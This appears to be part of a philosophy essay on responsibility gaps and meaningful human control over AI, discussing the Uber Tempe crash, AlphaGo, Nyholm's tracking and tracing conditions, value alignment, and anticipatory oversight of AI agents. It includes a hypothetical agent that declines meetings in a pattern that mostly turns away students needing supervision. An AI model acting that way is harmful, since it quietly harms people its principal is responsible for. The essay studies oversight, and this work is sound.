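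The criminal outcome was much simpler. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) took the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, and in March 2019 found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

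This outcome does not show that Vasquez was the only person morally responsible, or even the main one. The NTSB does not assign blame, but it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's own decision to cross there as contributing factors. According to 12News, Vasquez's lawyer said in court that "there's responsibility involving everybody here," including the state, Uber, his client and Herzberg.

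### The tests applied to AlphaGo

Nyholm also applies the track and trace theory to AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol and tentatively concludes that meaningful human control was lacking. Tracing was at best incomplete, because the developers did not quite understand the program's strategies and may not have thought much about the significance of what they had made. Tracking was also partial, because Lee later retired from competition after the game lost its charm for him, and a program that discourages the best human player arguably does not serve the values of Go.

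This verdict seems too strict. The tracing condition requires somebody to understand what a system can do and what its effects may be, but not every move it makes. DeepMind knew that AlphaGo could play Go extremely well, and it wanted the program to win. DeepMind also does better on Nyholm's own questions, because they require only a general understanding and the company could stop and update the program. Lee's retirement is a reason to regret the victory, but it is weak evidence that DeepMind lacked control of AlphaGo.

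### Many hands

Nyholm noted in 2018 that his questions might point to different people, and Roos de Jong developed this worry in a reply published in 2020. The worry is a new version of the problem of many hands. The passenger in a self-driving car may be best placed to see what it is doing, and the car is going to the shop because she wants to go there. But the engineers understand the car better, and the company that sold or rented it to her can update it. Each seems partly responsible, but perhaps none has enough control and understanding to be the obvious one to hold responsible.

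Tracking and tracing can likewise involve different groups. A system may track the reasons of one group while only another group understands it, and Nyholm points out that the two groups might refuse to share responsibility. He concedes that both accounts are best seen as idealisations. They describe how to fill a responsibility gap in theory but may be hard to apply to real cases.

How damaging this is depends on what one wants from the accounts. In the Herzberg case, the six questions show what each party could have done to prevent her death, though they do not identify one responsible party. This is enough to criticise each party for something but not to say how much blame each deserves, so there may still be a responsibility gap in Nyholm's loose sense.

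One reply is to design systems so that control and responsibility stay together. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties for such systems. Designers should specify the morally significant situations in which a system may operate. The humans and the system should have compatible representations of the task and of each other. People's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Finally, the system's actions should be explicitly linked to humans who are aware of their responsibility.

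The requirement to match responsibility with ability and authority is especially relevant to Tempe. Uber relied on one person to notice every emergency, although she had no authority over the braking rules or the number of operators. A company that followed the requirement would have to give its drivers more support or accept more of the responsibility. Following it could prevent some conflicts between the answers to Nyholm's questions, but the requirement is less helpful after a company has ignored it and someone has died.

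Designers also need to know how far a system meets the conditions. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can satisfy to varying degrees. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, similarly regards meaningful human control as a principle to guide design rather than an end-state. Both views fit Nyholm's concession, because an ideal can help engineers choose between two designs even if neither fully achieves it.

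Another reply is to share the responsibility. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Benjamin Lang, Nyholm and Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby (2023) argue that when nobody can fully inspect how a medical system works, the people and organisations involved should voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for its errors, even where they are not strictly blameworthy. This removes the need to find one person who meets every criterion. But it works only if they agree to do it, and Nyholm expects people to avoid responsibility for bad outcomes. Hospitals and developers could agree on their shares before they start using a system, when nobody yet knows who will have an error to answer for.

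## Does control depend on alignment?

Nyholm's other worry about the two accounts of control concerns tracking, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) describe as the alignment of a system with what the relevant people value, intend and have reason to want. Nyholm concludes from this description that tracking is virtually the same as value alignment. If so, a leading theory of how humans stay responsible for AI depends on a task that, he argues, nobody clearly has a duty to carry out.

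He thinks his own account has the same problem. One of his six questions is whose preferences a machine conforms to, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, understands value alignment as AI conforming to human preferences. So if a car conforms to its passenger's preferences, it is aligned with her in Russell's sense, and Nyholm's question is partly answered too. Nyholm claims only that his account overlaps with value alignment, because there are other views of alignment and his account includes five other questions.

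In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Atay Kozlovski calls tracking a form of the alignment problem, which a system solves if it can identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and respond appropriately.

### What alignment would have to achieve

A system that fits somebody's values does not automatically make anybody responsible for what it does. Nyholm does not list what else is necessary, but his chapter suggests three requirements:

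- The system tracks the reasons of the right people.
- Those people, or others on their team, understand the system and the moral significance of using it.
- Somebody has the duty to make sure that the system fits those reasons.

Suppose the cancer system recommends the treatments that a hospital's doctors have reason to want, but only the manufacturer's engineers understand the system, and the manufacturer refuses to share responsibility for its use. The system is aligned with the doctors, but it may still be unclear who should answer for its mistakes.

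### Whose values?

Even the basic task of making a system fit the right values is difficult. Nyholm first asks whose values these should be, and cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argued in 2020 that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than seek the one true morality for AI. This may be a good way to choose values for AI that affects everyone. But such principles don't belong to anyone in particular, so knowing that a system follows them doesn't tell us who controls it.

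If people's values conflict, the system may have to favor some values over others, and powerful people may make it serve their own interests at other people's expense. For example, a hospital's managers may want cheaper treatments than its patients do.

Even people who agree on their values must specify them in a way that a machine can reliably follow. In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) repeats Russell's comparison with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. A system can also pursue one value in a way that damages others. The cancer system would do this if it gave patients a few more weeks of life but caused them terrible pain.

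Kozlovski adds that reasons sometimes don't settle what to do. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Kozlovski thinks such cases are common and that designers cannot deal with them just by giving every reason a numerical weight. For instance, an officer facing a mutiny has to balance justice, deterrence and reconciliation, and no calculation will show which response is best.

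Kozlovski's point matters more for explanation than for blame. If a system recommends giving an organ to one patient when it could reasonably have chosen another, it has not necessarily made a mistake. Kozlovski accepts that, for blame, it may be enough to ensure that a decision did not rest on bad reasons. But the doctor may be unable to explain the system's choice to the other patient. One possible solution comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks people can give themselves a new reason to choose an option by committing to it. In that case, a system could not simply track reasons people already have, because somebody would first have to make the commitment.

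### A gap in the remedy

Nyholm's central argument does not depend on alignment being difficult. It depends on whose job alignment is. With its assumptions written out, it runs as follows:

1. Filling gaps in blame for what AI systems do requires meaningful human control over them.
2. Meaningful human control requires tracking.
3. Tracking is value alignment.
4. It seems that somebody should have the duty to secure value alignment, but nobody clearly has it.
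5. So there may be a responsibility gap about the very thing that is necessary to fill the other gaps.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise describes tracking as foundational for bridging the responsibility gap.

Nyholm concludes cautiously that "we seem to potentially have a problem" if blame depends on alignment and nobody clearly has to secure it.

### Does the missing duty matter?

Some of the objections in this part use points that Nyholm and other philosophers have published, but none come from published replies to his chapter.

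Control requires a system to be aligned, but nobody needs to have had a duty to align it. A company might align its cancer system only because hospitals won't buy one that gives bad advice. If the system then tracks the right reasons and the doctors understand it well enough, the doctors can be responsible for how they use it. Without the duty, the remedy is less reliable, especially if companies are as reluctant to align their systems voluntarily as Nyholm expects, but it is still possible.

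The argument may also use "alignment" in two senses. Tracking concerns one system and the people relevant to it, whereas Nyholm's claim about the missing duty concerns future AI and human values in general. A carmaker can have a duty to make its cars respond to traffic law even if nobody has a duty to align all future AI with human values. The two senses are more similar for a very powerful system, because the relevant people might include everyone. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that humans could have meaningful control over systems that reprogram themselves in unpredictable ways, and they include artificial general intelligence among these.

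They also explain in a note that the machine does not have to respond to moral values itself. Tracking applies to the whole system of humans and machines, so the humans can do some of the responding. A test car with poor software might meet the condition if an attentive driver reliably corrected its mistakes. Tracking therefore differs somewhat from value alignment, which usually concerns how the AI itself behaves. The difference matters less when a system acts too quickly for anyone to correct it.

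Alignment is not enough for control either. An AI system could do exactly what people value even if nobody understood it or could stop it. In his 2022 article, Nyholm lists alignment as one of five aspects of control, along with understanding a thing, monitoring it, being able to intervene, and being able to change or stop it. He thinks people can have more or less of each. So by his standards, someone who supervises a badly aligned machine, understands it and can stop it may have enough control to be responsible for what it does. The premise that control requires tracking fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory better than Nyholm's.

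The most serious objection is that designing for control may be a strict duty of precaution. Gaps in blame arise when AI does harm, and everyone agrees that companies must take care not to cause harm. If a carmaker cannot make its cars respond to pedestrians, it must keep them off the road. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci assume that designers already have a responsibility to design for all the relevant reasons. Nyholm answers the harm-prevention objection by saying that doing good is an end in itself, but that doesn't help him here, because this argument is about blame for harm. The missing positive duty matters mainly for beneficial systems that nobody builds, and those systems do no harm that anyone could be blamed for.

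### Which reasons should a system track?

Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that the tracking condition is ambiguous, because philosophers use the word "reason" in two senses. A motivating reason is what leads somebody to act. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. If it is not going to rain, Alida has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

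Veluwenkamp argues that control requires responding to normative reasons. A drug addict has motivating reasons for taking drugs, such as an irresistible desire for a high, but lacks control because they cannot act on the good reasons for stopping. The tracking condition comes from theories that explain responsibility in this way, so Veluwenkamp thinks it should concern normative reasons too.

If this is right, tracking differs from alignment in Russell's sense, because people can prefer things that they have no good reason to want. Kozlovski doubts that a machine should always ignore such preferences. Suppose a gambling addict tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, planning to gamble away a child's college fund. This is a terrible decision, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse.

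Veluwenkamp also sees a problem in using tracking to decide who is responsible. Supporters of the theory want to say that the people in control are those whose reasons the system tracks. But according to some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same normative reasons. If braking would save a life, the passenger, the engineer and the lawmaker all have the same reason to want the car to brake. A car that brakes then tracks all of their reasons equally.

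His preferred solution is to let tracing alone determine who is responsible. Tracking would still require a system to respond to the right reasons and facts, but it would not identify anyone to blame. This would weaken Nyholm's argument, because somebody could be responsible for a badly aligned system. That seems correct, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is to blame even though the weapon does not respond to the normative reasons against attacking.

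### Control gaps

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that some harms done by machines are nobody's fault, and that blame for the rest falls indirectly on designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is a "control gap", which exists when a machine is riskier than is morally acceptable. Such a machine has causal control over what happens, but this falls short of the guidance control it ought to imitate.

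This view removes the first premise of Nyholm's argument, but alignment still matters because a machine that imitates guidance control has to respond to reasons. The view also makes it easier to see why somebody would have a duty to act, since keeping risks acceptable is a matter of avoiding harm. But we cannot tell from a list of people who might deserve indirect blame which of them does, so there could still be a gap in Nyholm's loose sense.

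*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) proposes dividing the concept of a responsibility gap into two. In an "epistemic responsibility gap", it is difficult to identify who is to blame. A "control misalignment" is a problem with how people and machines share control, which is different from a failure of value alignment. The Herzberg case plausibly includes both, since it is hard to say who was most to blame and the safety driver had more responsibility than authority. The distinction is useful because an inquiry might solve the first problem, but only a change in the system or the organisation would solve the second.

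### A duty for people who use AI agents

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, answer more directly the question of who must make a system fit human values. They discuss AI agents, which carry out many actions with little supervision. In their main example, an agent handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She would lose the benefit of the agent if she checked every action. But if she looks only at individual decisions, she may miss a harmful pattern. Each declined meeting may seem unimportant, even though most of the people the agent turned away that week were students who needed supervision.

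Baum and colleagues think she must therefore set a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. The agenda covers the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which values it should consider, and when it must hand a decision back to a human. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. They see this as a way to make the agent track her distal reasons.

They base her duty to do this on her role. Drivers must guard against collisions, and surgeons against harm during operations. Likewise, the head of a research group must protect confidential work and her students' supervision. When she delegates to an agent, she guards against these harms by setting and maintaining a good agenda, so her role requires her to do it. Roles also provide a reply to Veluwenkamp. Even if everyone has a reason to protect confidential work, the agent is tracking the reasons that apply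 to *her* as head of this group.

If the agent does harm despite a good agenda and careful inspection, she isn't to blame, but she still owes an explanation to the people affected. If the agent ignored her agenda, the company that provided the agent must answer for that. Sometimes she and the company must both answer fully.

When one person has decided to use an agent, this proposal largely supplies the duty-holder that Nyholm found missing. But the duty to guard against harm is a negative responsibility, so it does not require anyone to create or use a beneficial agent. The research leader also cannot make an agent follow her agenda if its provider has not made that technically possible. Baum and colleagues accept that current agents do not seem to meet their requirements, and conclude that people should postpone high-risk uses until agents meet them. This closes much of the gap in blame,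 because anyone who goes ahead anyway is at fault. It does not settle who, if anyone, must do the work needed for agents to meet the requirements.

The proposal also covers only cases with a single human in charge. Baum and colleagues leave out cases where several people share oversight, the user is an institution, or several agents negotiate with one another. The problem of many hands is most likely to arise in these cases.

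### Is more control always better?

All these proposals treat control as something to secure. Nyholm argued in 2022 that complete control over AI is not always good. He takes one example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. If a self-driving car obeys every spoken order, a passenger who says "stop" on a motorway may cause a serious crash.

This example is a good objection to direct control, but not to tracking. The car responds to the passenger's proximal reason and fails to respond to her more distal reason to arrive safely. A car that waited for a safe place to stop would obey her less directly but might be under more meaningful human control.

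Nyholm's other argument is about the value of control itself. Many philosophers think self-control is good in itself, and most people think controlling another person is bad in itself. Nyholm suggests that some AI systems are extensions of the agency of the people or organisations using them, so keeping control of such a system can be a form of self-control. He compares losing control of one to drinking too much and losing control of a car.

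A robot that looks and behaves like a human is different, because complete control over it could represent one person's control over another. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have humanlike minds, so he thinks such control would be objectionable as a symbol rather than as a wrong to the robot. But losing control of the robot could be dangerous, so he recommends not making humanlike robots without a very strong reason.

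The symbolic objection seems much less important than safety, and Nyholm does not suggest giving up control of a dangerous robot to avoid it. But his recommendation implies that designers should ask how much control, and what kind, they need to prevent harm and keep somebody responsible, rather than simply maximise control. If a robot would require an objectionable kind of control, they can often give it a less human form, as Nyholm thinks Tesla could do with its household robot.
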